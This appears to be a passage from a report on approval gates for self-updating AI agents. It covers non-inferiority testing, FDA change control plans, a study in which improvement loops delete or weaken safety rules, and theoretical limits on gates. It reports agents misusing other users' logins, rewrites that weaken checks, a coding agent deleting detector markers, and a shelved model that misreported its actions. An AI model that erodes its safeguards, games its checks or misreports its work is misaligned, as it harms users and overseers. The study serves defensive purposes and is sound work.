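The software under study classifies patients as ill or healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly classifies as healthy. An update is acceptable relative to an earlier version if it loses no more than a set margin on either measure and improves at least one. In the simulations, the margin is 5 percentage points.

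Suppose each update lowers one of two measures by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, alternating which one falls. The table shows the total change since the original version.

| After update | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable relative to the previous version? | Acceptable relative to the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | +1.25 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | −1.25 | −1.25 | Yes | No |
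| 3 | −3.75 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | −2.5 | −2.5 | Yes | No |
| 8 | −5 | −5 | Yes | No |

A gate that compares each update with its predecessor accepts all of them. After eight updates both measures are down 5 points, and after sixteen they are down 10. The example involves no measurement error, so more test data wouldn't help.

A gate that compares each update with the original rejects the second one, because the gate requires an improvement on at least one measure and that update is worse on both. If the gate checked only the 5-point margin, it would accept six updates and reject the seventh, which leaves sensitivity 6.25 points below the original.

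### Which version to compare with

Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies, running each 50 times. In one simulation, the proposals deteriorated over 200 steps in the alternating way shown above. In another, they improved for 15 steps, then declined and improved in alternating ten-step stretches until step 100. The table gives averages for both simulations. Specificity was almost the same as sensitivity throughout.

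| New version compared with | Steady decline: updates approved | Final sensitivity | Bad approvals | Ups and downs: updates approved | Final sensitivity | Bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last approved version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 1.18 | 2.7 | 80.1% | 0.02 |
| Original version | 1.2 | 77.9% | 0.06 | 42.4 | 74.9% | 6.30 |
| All approved versions | 1.0 | 77.8% | 0 | 1.9 | 79.9% | 0 |
| No updates allowed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 0 |

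An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. The bad approval count is the expected number of bad approvals over a set number of recent steps, here 15. The table gives the highest count during the run.

In the first simulation, comparing each update with the last approved version led to bio-creep, a gradual decline across approved updates, and sensitivity fell by about 7 points. Comparing updates with the original version prevented this but worked badly in the second simulation, because the original was a very low standard once the software had improved by about 10 points. The gate then approved many updates that lost most of the gain.

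Comparing each candidate with all approved versions worked in both cases. On each measure, the candidate has to stay within the margin of the best level any approved version has reached, so small declines over successive updates can't add up to more than that margin.

Developers should keep an agent's old versions working so that the gate can rerun them. Feng and colleagues test every version on newly collected data, and an agent's gate should do the same, because luck has probably inflated the highest stored score (the winner's curse). Rerunning old versions takes compute, and it may become impossible if a provider withdraws the model they used.

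### A budget for bad approvals

Even with the right comparison, lucky approvals can add up over many proposals. Feng and colleagues therefore give the policy that compares with all approved versions an error budget. In the simulations, this budget keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 steps. Each proposal uses part of the budget, which the policy gets back when that test drops out of the window. Spread evenly over the 15 steps, the budget allows an error level of about 1.3% per proposal.

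The policy tests each candidate against the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Because the order is fixed, every comparison can use the proposal's full error level. If the policy ran the comparisons in parallel and accepted a candidate that passed any one of them, it would have to divide that level among them.

If the limit on bad approvals applies over an endless window, the policy uses up its allowance and never regains it, so it eventually approves almost nothing. A short window lets updates continue but gives a weaker guarantee over a long run. A limit of 0.2 bad approvals per 15 steps still permits about two in 150 steps.

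Another version of the policy allows more bad approvals with each proven improvement. An approved version becomes a new "benchmark" only after it is proven better than the last benchmark, and the limit on bad approvals is proportional to the number of benchmarks. If the limit depended on the number of approvals instead, a developer could raise it without improving anything, by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

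The budget slows down good updates. In a simulation where every proposal improved both measures by 4 points, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% with the budget, 77.1% with comparison to the last version and 79.0% with no gate. The paper's table shows every updating policy finishing at about 80%, so the delay lowered performance during the run but not at the end. However, the paper's text mentions a 4% difference in final performance between two of the policies.

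Changing conditions are harder to handle. In the last simulation, the proposed version was worse than the current one on average but better at certain times. With the error budget, average sensitivity over the run was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for software that never changed. An agent can face the same difficulty if its users' tasks change from month to month.

Feng and colleagues conclude that none of their policies can control errors indefinitely without greatly reducing performance. They suggest that human experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

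### Pre-authorized changes to medical AI

US rules now follow a similar pattern. In December 2022, Congress enacted the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, which lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with its device. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. The device must be safe and effective even without those changes.

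The law also limits which version of a device later devices can be compared with. Many devices reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. Under the U.S. Code, only the version authorized before the planned changes can serve as the predicate, so a series of pre-authorized changes can't lower the standard for the next device. However, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a changed version can become a predicate after the agency clears it in a later submission.

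That guidance also recommends comparing each modified version with both the original and the last modified version, testing changes individually and together, and describing their cumulative impact. It says the manufacturer should set acceptance criteria in advance and leave out any change that fails them, unless the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current edition, keeps the three parts of a plan: the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The guidance consists of recommendations, but a manufacturer that departs from its own authorized plan can face legal action.

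Comparing each update with the original and the last version is a good minimum, but it can miss a gradual decline. Suppose an agent's score rises from 70% to 80% and then falls 1 point with each of the next ten updates. If the check allows a loss of up to 2 points, all ten updates pass against both versions, and the score ends up back at 70%. Also comparing each update with the best approved version would stop the decline after two updates.

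The rules are still developing, especially for systems closer to today's agents. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. The approach is also spreading beyond the US. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (RAPS) reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalized principles for agencies that want to adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs).

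### Safeguards that hide each other's loss

Comparing an agent with the right version can reveal bio-creep. *Masked Erosion*, a study from October 2026, examines a decline that even a perfect comparison of current behavior can miss. Agents often have several rules against the same harm. If one rule is enough to prevent it, deleting another causes almost no measurable change, so the deletion is "masked" even though the agent has lost a backup.

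The main experiments used AppWorld, a simulated world of apps and users. The agent's notes contained passwords, and in some tasks the note for the app it needed held another user's working login. An automatic check recorded harm if the agent used that login for anything beyond signing in or changed the other user's account. Four written safeguards addressed this harm:

- an owner label on every note
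- a match check, which compares a noted login with the user's own before using it
- an account check, which confirms after login that the account belongs to the user
- a general rule to use only the user's own logins

The researchers measured harm for all 16 combinations of these safeguards, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent's model. Some of the results were:

| Safeguards in place | Runs with harm |
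|---|---|
| All four | 0% |
| Owner label only | 0% |
| Match check only | 0.8% |
| Account check and general rule | 5.8% |
| General rule only | 16.7% |
| Account check only | 41.7% |
| None | 69.2% |

In the study, a combination counts as protected if harm is at most 5%. Its margin, called the "safeguard margin" here to distinguish it from the non-inferiority margin, is the smallest number of deletions that would leave it unprotected. The full set has a safeguard margin of 2, because removing the owner label and the match check raises harm to 5.8%. The account check looks weaker than it is because the automatic audit counted the check itself as misuse of the login. If the check is not counted as misuse, the safeguard margin is 3, and the study's conclusions stay the same.

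Next, the researchers ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. To test the gate, each round in 393 of these loops proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard, and the gate decided whether to allow it. In the other 18 loops, a language model rewrote the agent's instructions freely. A typical loop had eight rounds, each with a batch of 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap.

The table shows five of the gates in AppWorld, with six loops each. The starting agent solved 40% of ordinary tasks.

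| Gate | Accepts a new version if | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final safeguard margin | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | It solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 36% |
| Batch veto | It also causes no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 41% |
| Audit veto | It solves more tasks and causes little harm, none of it new, in 120 extra runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 44% |
| Removal test | It solves more tasks and stays protected when any one safeguard is removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 37% |
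| Paired test | It solves significantly more tasks | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 39% |

One gate accepted an update only if neither half of the batch declined and at least one improved. It lost protection in 2 of 6 loops. A veto that checked only a fifth of the trap tasks lost protection in all 3 of its loops. A gate that sent only safeguard-weakening edits to the paired test kept all four safeguards in all 6 loops. Of the last two of the ten rules, one froze safety text and the other added a harm limit to the paired test.

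### Deletions that pass by luck

In AppWorld, deleting a safeguard had little real effect on task success, so whether a deletion was accepted usually depended on chance. The greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions and the paired test accepted 4%. Four of the six greedy loops ended with no safeguards at all. Their apparent gains vanished on fresh tasks, where the final agents solved 36% and the starting agent solved 40%.

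Three gates that ignored harm accepted 32 deletions that left the agent protected. None of the 114 trap tasks in the batches used for those decisions showed any new harm. This is expected, because masked deletions added new harm in about 1.6% of trap runs on average, so a batch with four trap tasks has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.984⁴) of revealing it. A gate would need about 200 trap tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a deletion that adds harm in 0.8% of runs.

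The paired test has a good record partly because it accepts very few edits. In simulated decisions, it accepted an edit that truly raised success by 7.5 points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for greedy acceptance. Relaxing the paired test's significance level from 5% to 20% increased its acceptance of that edit to 54%, but also its acceptance of masked deletions from 4% to 17%.

The gate also gets a new chance to make a mistake in every round. The researchers project that a paired test at the 5% level leaves the agent unprotected with a probability of 0.3% after 8 rounds, 19% after 64 and 77% after 200. Spreading one error budget over all the rounds removes nearly all of this risk, but by round 64 such a gate would accept even a 27.5-point improvement only 4% of the time. These figures come from chaining the estimated acceptance rates, so they assume that the tasks and proposals never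 change.

### Deletions that raise task success

A statistical test can't protect a safeguard that really does slow the agent down. In OpsSim, a simulated operations service used to study this problem, the agent clears out old cache entries and locks. As a trap, a note suggests a broad delete command or administrator rights, but using either would also remove something still in use. The most important safeguard tells the agent to ask the owner before deleting anything.

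When the agent had only three steps per task, following all the safeguards left it too few steps to finish the work. It solved 30% of ordinary tasks with the safeguards and 100% without them. Under this limit, 7 of 12 loops with the paired test ended unprotected, compared with 11 of 12 with greedy acceptance. The test worked as designed, because deleting safeguards really did improve task success.

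The researchers varied the share of ordinary tasks lost to the safeguards by giving the agent a fourth step and having some owners never answer. The first column below shows that share, and the others show how many of six loops ended unprotected.

| Tasks lost to the safeguards | Greedy, 40 tasks | Paired test, 40 tasks | Paired test, other batch sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | |
| 3% | 4 | 0 | 5 (120 tasks) |
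| 8% | 5 | 1 | 5 (120 tasks) |
| 15% | 3 | 6 | 0 (20 tasks) |
| 32% | 5 | 4 | |

With larger batches, the gate accepted the deletion of safeguards that blocked fewer tasks. An exact paired test at the 5% level requires at least five fixes if nothing breaks. Deleting a check that blocks 15% of tasks fixes about 3 tasks in a batch of 20, which is too few, but about 6 in a batch of 40, which is enough. Before running the loops, the researchers predicted that the gate would typically stop protecting the safeguards once they blocked 20% of tasks with batches of 20, 9% with batches of 40 and 3% with batches of 120.

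The results are in the predicted direction, but the 120-task evidence is weaker than it looks because those batches drew repeatedly from only 60 ordinary tasks. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 acceptances. The 20-task loops don't have this problem.

Testing on more tasks, as is usually advised, makes useful updates easier to find. But if the gate measures only task success, updates that remove safeguards that lower task success also count as useful. A separate rule for safeguards therefore becomes more important as the success test becomes more sensitive.

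Agents also weaken safeguards without deleting them. Across the free-rewriting loops and a related set, the gates accepted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on fresh tasks by 7.5 points on average. In some of the free-rewriting loops, a model was instructed to make the agent cheaper to run. One rewrite from this kind of model told the agent to confirm an account only if it already doubted who owned the login. With no other safeguard in place, that wording allowed harm in 63% of runs, compared with 38% for the original.

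### What harm audits miss

Testing for harm prevents the worst outcome. The batch veto's trap tasks revealed new harm in 14 of the 18 cases where a deletion left the agent unprotected, but in only 2 of 29 cases where the deletion was masked. The audit veto used 120 extra runs and kept every AppWorld loop protected, but five of its six final agents had a safeguard margin of only 1.

An audit of this size works well when safeguards don't overlap. In a version of OpsSim where each trap had exactly one safeguard, the audit veto rejected all 23 deletions that greedy acceptance would have allowed. The batch veto still lost protection in 5 of 6 loops, because its four trap tasks often included none that the deleted safeguard covered.

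The loss of backup safeguards becomes visible when something else changes. The researchers replaced DeepSeek with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, in the final agents from the AppWorld loops and compared only agents that were still protected under DeepSeek. After the swap, agents from gates without a significance test misused logins in 30% of runs, compared with 0.4% for agents from the paired test. One agent that had passed the batch veto but kept only the match check caused harm in 2.5% of runs under DeepSeek and 57.5% under Qwen3-30B.

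The weaker model relied mainly on the owner label. It caused harm in 2 of 200 runs with the label and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with the label alone, and in 89 of 200 without the label. Either the label or the match check was enough for DeepSeek, so a gate that tested only DeepSeek treated the two as interchangeable.

This result calls for some caution because Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few developers would deploy it for this work. With two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap in the same comparison was only 2.5 points. The danger is therefore greatest when a company moves an agent's instructions to a cheaper, weaker model, for example to handle routine requests.

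The prompt optimizer GEPA produced a related failure. In three optimization runs scored only on task success, the final agents kept every credential rule word for word, but two of them had turned the note template into an instruction to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still followed the rules and caused no harm. Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 of 40 runs with one agent and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with 0 of 80 with the starting agent. With so few runs and harmful events, these results show only that the failure can happen. A list of safeguards would not have prevented it, because GEPA made the harmful change in text that nobody had labeled as a safeguard.

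### Two remedies and their price

The simpler remedy is to prevent the agent from changing its safety text. In four free-rewriting loops, the researchers restored the original safety text before each test. The final agents solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, the highest rate of any free-rewriting group. They caused no harm with DeepSeek and caused harm in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. In the three-step version of OpsSim, the researchers froze only the rule about asking the owner. All six loops stayed protected, and task success was 5 points lower than with greedy acceptance.

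That is a small drawback, but the developer has to know which safeguard matters most. Freezing the text also doesn't stop the agent from undermining it elsewhere. One of the AppWorld agents added a tip outside the frozen part that discouraged "extra profile/account checks".

The removal test takes more work but doesn't require knowing which safeguard is key. It deletes each safeguard from the candidate in turn, runs the result on 30 trap tasks and requires harm to stay at or below 5% every time. In AppWorld it protected all six loops without lowering task success relative to greedy acceptance. In three-step OpsSim it also protected all six, but the agents had to keep three safeguards that used up their steps. Task success was 65%, 35 points below greedy acceptance.

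Whether a 35-point drop is too much to accept for the safeguards depends on the harm they prevent. It probably is for an agent that tidies temporary files. If the agent can delete a company's only database, it may be better to keep the safeguards and give the agent more steps. In OpsSim, one extra step eliminated the drop.

With 30 tasks and a 5% limit, a version that causes harm 10% of the time still passes the removal test 18% of the time. With 100 tasks, it passes about 6% of the time. The test also checks only whether safeguards exist and work, so it can miss rewrites that weaken them. In all three free-rewriting loops that used the test, the agent weakened the match check and the gate accepted the change.

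Adding a harm limit to the paired test worked less well, with 2 of 6 OpsSim loops ending unprotected. The limit allowed harm to rise by up to 10 points across the whole batch, but only a tenth of the tasks contained traps, so the agent could fail almost all of those and stay within it. A harm limit should apply to the trap tasks alone.

The study doesn't show how often real agents lose their safeguards this way. It covers two simulated environments, each with one kind of harm and four written rules, and the researchers planted deletions in most loops. Strong models also avoided several other harms without being told to. In a customer-service test, for instance, DeepSeek asked for confirmation before each of the 136 changes it made, even after the researchers deleted the rule requiring it.

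The researchers registered 177 predictions in advance. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, and the other 15 held in part or couldn't be scored. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, 7 held. None of the failures reversed a claim, but they are a reason to trust the mechanism more than the exact rates.

### A procedure for long runs

These results suggest four additions to a gate that will handle many updates. Nobody has tested them together, and the numbers below are illustrative.

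The developer should keep the last version that people fully reviewed. The gate should compare every candidate with that version, with the incumbent, and, on each protected measure, with the approved version that scored best. Only a person should be able to replace the reviewed version, and only after a full audit. Otherwise the agent could lower its own standard through a series of approved updates.

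**Cumulative loss budgets.** A gate that limits how many tasks each update can break also needs a limit on the total across updates. In the running example, let the anchor be the incumbent, which solves 700 of 1,000 tasks. Suppose each update may break at most 5% of the tasks its predecessor solved, and all updates together may break at most 7% of the anchor's 700 tasks, or 49. The counts below include only breakages that repeated runs have confirmed.

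| Version | Tasks solved | Broken since the previous version | Anchor's tasks now broken | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 700 | – | – | – |
| Update 1 | 715 | 21 (3.0%) | 21 (3.0%) | Accept |
| Update 2 | 730 | 20 (2.8%) | 38 (5.4%) | Accept |
| Update 3 | 745 | 22 (3.0%) | 55 (7.9%) | Reject |

Each update raises the total and stays within the 5% limit, but by the third, people who learned to rely on the anchor would find 55 of its 700 tasks broken. The agent can repair some of them and resubmit the update, or a person can decide that the gains justify the losses and set a new anchor.

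Safety scores need tighter limits on cumulative loss. The incumbent passes 98% of its safety items. With a 2-point margin on each update, it could lose 1 point every time and pass 88% after ten updates. Limiting the total loss across updates to 2 points would stop this decline after two updates.

The gate should measure total loss by running the anchor and the candidate on the same tasks, because adding up separate estimates also accumulates their errors. With 5 flips on 200 safety items, one estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The sum of ten such estimates from separate runs has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is larger than the whole budget.

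After a set number of accepted updates, the developer should run a full audit that tests more than the gate does for each update. The audit should use fresh tasks, repeat the safety items, and test the agent with each safeguard removed. People should read all changes to instructions since the last audit, including text that nobody has labeled as safety text, because GEPA's harmful changes were in text of that kind. Scheduling audits by number of accepted updates is better than using a fixed interval, because the couple of years that Feng and colleagues suggest for medical software would be far too long for an agent that updates itself daily.

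The same instructions can be safe with one model and unsafe with another. Before an agent switches models, or sends some of its work to a cheaper one, the developer should repeat the full audit with the new model. The developer should also rerun the anchor's instructions with the new model. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of the new model with the effect of the updates.

A developer who knows which weaker model the agent may use can test with it from the start. When the researchers ran the removal test in AppWorld with Qwen3-30B, the gate accepted no deletions in six loops. The agents kept all their safeguards, still solved 40% of ordinary tasks with DeepSeek, and caused no harm with either model.

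## What the gate costs and how to lower the cost

Audits, repeated runs and removal tests make a gate safer, but they also use compute, delay good updates and cause more of them to be rejected. People also have to read the results. At half an hour each, 20 proposals a week take ten hours to review. A gate also keeps old faults in place for longer. In the running example, rejecting the candidate leaves two unsafe behaviors that it would have fixed.

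### The value of a proposal

A simple formula puts most of these costs on one scale:

value per proposal = π(1 − β)*g* − (1 − π)α*L* − *c*

- π is the share of proposals that are real improvements.
- β is the chance that the gate rejects a real improvement, so 1 − β is the gate's power, the chance that it accepts one.
- *g* is the average gain from accepting a real improvement.
- α is the chance that the gate accepts a proposal that is no improvement.
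- *L* is the average loss from accepting one of those.
- *c* is the cost of testing and reviewing one proposal, in the same unit as *g* and *L*.

Suppose one proposal in five is a real improvement (π = 0.2), and a real improvement adds 2 points to the success rate. A loose gate has a power of 0.8 and a false acceptance rate of 0.4. A strict gate has a power of 0.4 and a false acceptance rate of 0.05. Leaving out *c*, the loose gate is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.4 × *L*, or 0.32 − 0.32*L* points per proposal. The strict gate is worth 0.16 − 0.04*L*. The two gates are worth the same when 0.16 = 0.28*L*, or when *L* is about 0.57 points.

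| Average loss from a bad update (*L*) | Loose gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 points | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.57 points | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 point | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 points | −0.32 | 0.08 |
| 4 points | −0.96 | 0 |

If *L* is above 1 point, the loose gate is worse than making no updates. But many proposals that don't improve the agent have no effect, which lowers the average loss. If three quarters of them have no effect and the rest lose 2 points each, *L* is 0.5 and the loose gate wins narrowly. This may partly explain why Hu and Tang found greedy acceptance so hard to beat over whole runs, despite its many mistakes.

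The break-even point also depends on the quality of the proposals. If half of them are real improvements, the loose gate is better until a bad update does about 2.3 points of harm. If only one in 20 is, the strict gate is better once the harm exceeds about 0.12 points. An agent probably finds its easy improvements first, so a loose gate that was right at the start may need to be tightened later.

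A developer can also pay for a better gate. Suppose 13% of results flip, as in the running example, and the gate uses a paired test at the 5% level. Detecting a 2-point gain with a power of 0.4 takes about 630 tasks, and a power of 0.8 takes about 2,000. Running both versions on the extra tasks adds about 2,760 runs per proposal. In return, the gate gains 0.2 × 0.4 × 2, or 0.16 points per proposal, which is 16 more successes a week for an agent that handles 10,000 tasks. If the gain lasts ten weeks, the extra testing pays off when one success is worth more than about 17 test runs. If it lasts a year, the figure is about 3. (A test that can stop early, like PACE's, needs fewer runs when a candidate is clearly good.)

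The formula accounts for delay in *g*. If a later update would replace this one after ten weeks, two weeks of testing reduce its gain by a fifth.

### Harms that don't average out

The formula works for losses that later gains can make up for. It can go badly wrong for a severe or irreversible harm.

Suppose one bad update in 1,000 would lead the agent to delete a company's only database, and the gate catches such updates no more often than other bad ones. If the developer values the database at 100 points, this adds only 0.1 to *L*. With other losses averaging 0.3 points, *L* is 0.4, and the loose gate is still the better choice by the formula. Over 1,000 proposals, the loose gate has a 27% chance of letting through at least one update that destroys the database, compared with about 4% for the strict gate.

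A penalty of 100 points may be too low for losing a database. At 10,000 points the formula would recommend the strict gate, but the decision would then depend on a number nobody can justify and on how often such losses occur, which hasn't been measured. Using an average also assumes that the developer will still be in business to benefit from later gains, and a company that has lost its records may not survive that long.

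It makes more sense to limit the probability of such harms first, then use the formula to choose among the gates that meet the limit. If the developer accepts a 1% chance of losing the database over 1,000 proposals, the gate can let through at most about one in 80 of the updates that would cause it. A veto or a separate safety limit can enforce this. Such protection can make the agent worse at its tasks. In one simulated environment, keeping every safeguard that the removal test required lowered task success by 35 points.

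### Why no gate is perfect

Better tests can reduce both kinds of error, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The paper treats an agent as a computer program and uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. An update is an improvement if the new program scores higher than the old one.

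To prove this, let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let *q* be a program that first runs the gate on the proposal to replace *p* with *q*, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way. Because the gate always finishes, *q* finishes too. If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0 and is no improvement, so the acceptance was wrong. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1 and is an improvement, so the rejection was wrong.

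The argument works for any measure that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores better than another.

Several obvious ways around the theorem fail. A gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time can't exist, because an ordinary program could compute its probability of accepting and return the more likely verdict. That program would be the perfect gate that the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code from the agent makes *q* harder to write, but *q* still exists. Asking only for one improvement from a list doesn't help either, because no program can always pick one out when the list contains one. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, though people also make mistakes.

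Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is classical and that the result covers the worst case. Each guarantee is trivial to get separately, since a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update. An ordinary update, such as a new sentence in a spreadsheet skill, doesn't run the gate and then act contrary to its verdict, and noisy test results are a far more common source of error for such updates. The theorem matters more as agents become able to predict their gate's decisions. The coding agent that deleted the markers its detector relied on was a crude version of *q*, because it passed the test without actually being good.

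### What bounded testing restores, and what it misses

The proof needs programs with no time limit. If the gate instead gives each candidate at most *T* steps, and limits both the number of proposals and the time for generating each one, it can run everything. It will accept only candidates that score higher within the time limit, and it will find one whenever the proposals include one. The trick with *q* no longer works because the gate itself takes more than *T* steps, so a candidate that runs the gate inside itself hits the time limit and scores 0.

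This guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, and it assumes that the gate can calculate that score exactly, which a sample of noisy runs doesn't allow. Even with exact scores, Moser and colleagues show that a series of accepted updates can make an agent steadily worse. Their construction uses an even number of tasks. Each update makes the agent fast on one more task and wrong on another. With ten tasks, it goes like this:

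| Version | Right within the limit | Right, but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In general, with 2*k* tasks, the measured score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. The starting agent is an extreme case because it times out on every task, but the mechanism is realistic. A developer might stop each test after ten minutes, while users let the agent work for an hour.

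The usual protections don't detect this loss. Counting negative flips misses it because the gate had already marked the slow tasks as failures, so they can't flip from right to wrong. Comparing each candidate with the original version misses it too, because the candidate's measured score is higher. This is worse than bio-creep, in which comparison with an older version at least shows the decline. The remedy is to repeat the evaluation occasionally with a much longer time limit, which exposes the loss at once. Nobody yet knows how fast the true score could fall if the agent learned the schedule of these longer tests, so it seems wise to keep the schedule unpredictable.

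### Updates that outgrow the evidence

Test scores can also reward flexibility too much. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a "utility-learning tension", in which an agent can have good reason to make a change that raises its score now but weakens its ability to learn from limited data later.

The paper's example is a system that separates two groups of points with a polynomial curve and can raise the curve's degree whenever that improves the fit. A higher degree never makes the best fit to the known points worse, so increases keep passing a rule that rewards fit. Eventually the curve can match any labels, even random ones, and a good fit no longer predicts how well the curve will separate new points. The paper compares this to a coding agent that keeps adding templates, memories and tools until it passes the visible tests.

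They measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. They prove that the agent keeps its guarantee of learning from a finite sample, whatever the data look like, if and only if the VC dimension of the set of all predictors it could modify itself to use stays below a fixed limit. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because the union of many simple families can be very flexible.

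From this they derive a rule called Two-Gate, which accepts an update only if the new version stays inside a family of limited flexibility *K*, fixed in advance, and its measured error falls by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest plausible gap between measured and true error for anything in that family. The measured error may be up to ε too high for the old version and up to ε too low for the new one, so subtracting 2ε leaves a true improvement of at least τ. This minimum improvement also limits the number of updates. If the error starts at 30%, the best achievable is 10% and τ is 2 points, the gate can accept at most ten.

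Unlike the error budgets of other gates, the guarantee lets the gate reuse the same test data for any number of updates, but it requires a lot of data. Up to a constant, ε is √((*K* + log(1/δ)) / *n*), where *n* is the number of test items and δ is the accepted chance of error. If the constant is 1, *K* = 10, δ = 5% and *n* = 1,000, ε is about 11 points, so a candidate would need a measured gain of more than 22 points. Reducing ε to 1 point would take about 130,000 items.

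For a language agent, the formula requires an impractical number of items. A 1,000-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can take only finitely many forms, which limits *K* to about 16,600. At that limit, the formula requires roughly 166 million items. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that modern networks often do much better than such worst-case bounds predict, and that finding a usable measure of flexibility for a whole agent is an open problem. Their result therefore supports limiting how much an agent can add to itself more than it supports any particular threshold.

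### The price of staying close to the baseline

A developer who can't have a perfect gate may settle for a guarantee that the agent will never do much worse than it does now. Research on bandit problems quantifies what a learner gives up for such a guarantee. In these problems, the learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know.

In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They require the learner's total reward to always stay above a fixed share of what the default option would have earned. If the permitted shortfall is *s* (here 10%) and the default's average reward is μ, each use of the default adds *s* × μ to a budget. The learner may try something else only when the budget could cover a bad result.

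The obvious strategy is to use the default until the budget is large enough to cover everything that could go wrong, then explore freely. It wastes a lot of time. A better one, which they call Conservative UCB, explores whenever the budget allows and returns to the default when it runs low. They measure cost by regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Ordinary learning already has some regret, which grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Keeping the promise with Conservative UCB adds an amount of the order of

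*K* / (*s* × μ)

where *K* is now the number of alternatives and the formula leaves out a logarithmic factor. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid a cost of this order.

For an agent that solves 70% of its tasks and has five candidates to try, the expression gives about 70 lost successes at a permitted shortfall of 10% and about 700 at 1%. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, since the constants matter. The loss barely grows with the number of tasks, so an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a week could make it up fairly soon, while one that handles 50 might never do so.

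The paper's method loses more reward in harder settings. If rewards can change arbitrarily, as they might when users bring new kinds of work, the extra loss grows with 1 / (*s* × μ)², though nobody knew whether this was unavoidable. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the idea to tasks in which each action affects what happens next. The budget is harder to calculate in these tasks because the baseline's total reward over a given period can differ a lot from its long-run average.

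The loss from gating can be smaller under other assumptions. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) gives a bound on expected total loss relative to the baseline that grows only logarithmically with time. It helps that the baseline in that setting tries each option occasionally, so ordinary use also produces information about the alternatives. An incumbent agent never tries out its replacement, so a developer would have to arrange those trials.

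All of these guarantees concern total reward, so 700 solved tasks can offset a deleted database. Like the value formula, they need a separate limit on severe harm.

### A withheld release

In September 2026, OpenAI gave up a new model's capability gains because of safety concerns. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had regressed in two areas. It was less honest about which actions it had and hadn't taken, and it was more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

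CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) adds that users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have received the model in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had shelved the model and said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

This was a company's decision about a whole model, so it's only a partial guide to gates for self-updates. As in the running example, though, the model solved more tasks but lost some safe behavior. OpenAI had made the opposite choice in the 2025 sycophancy episode.

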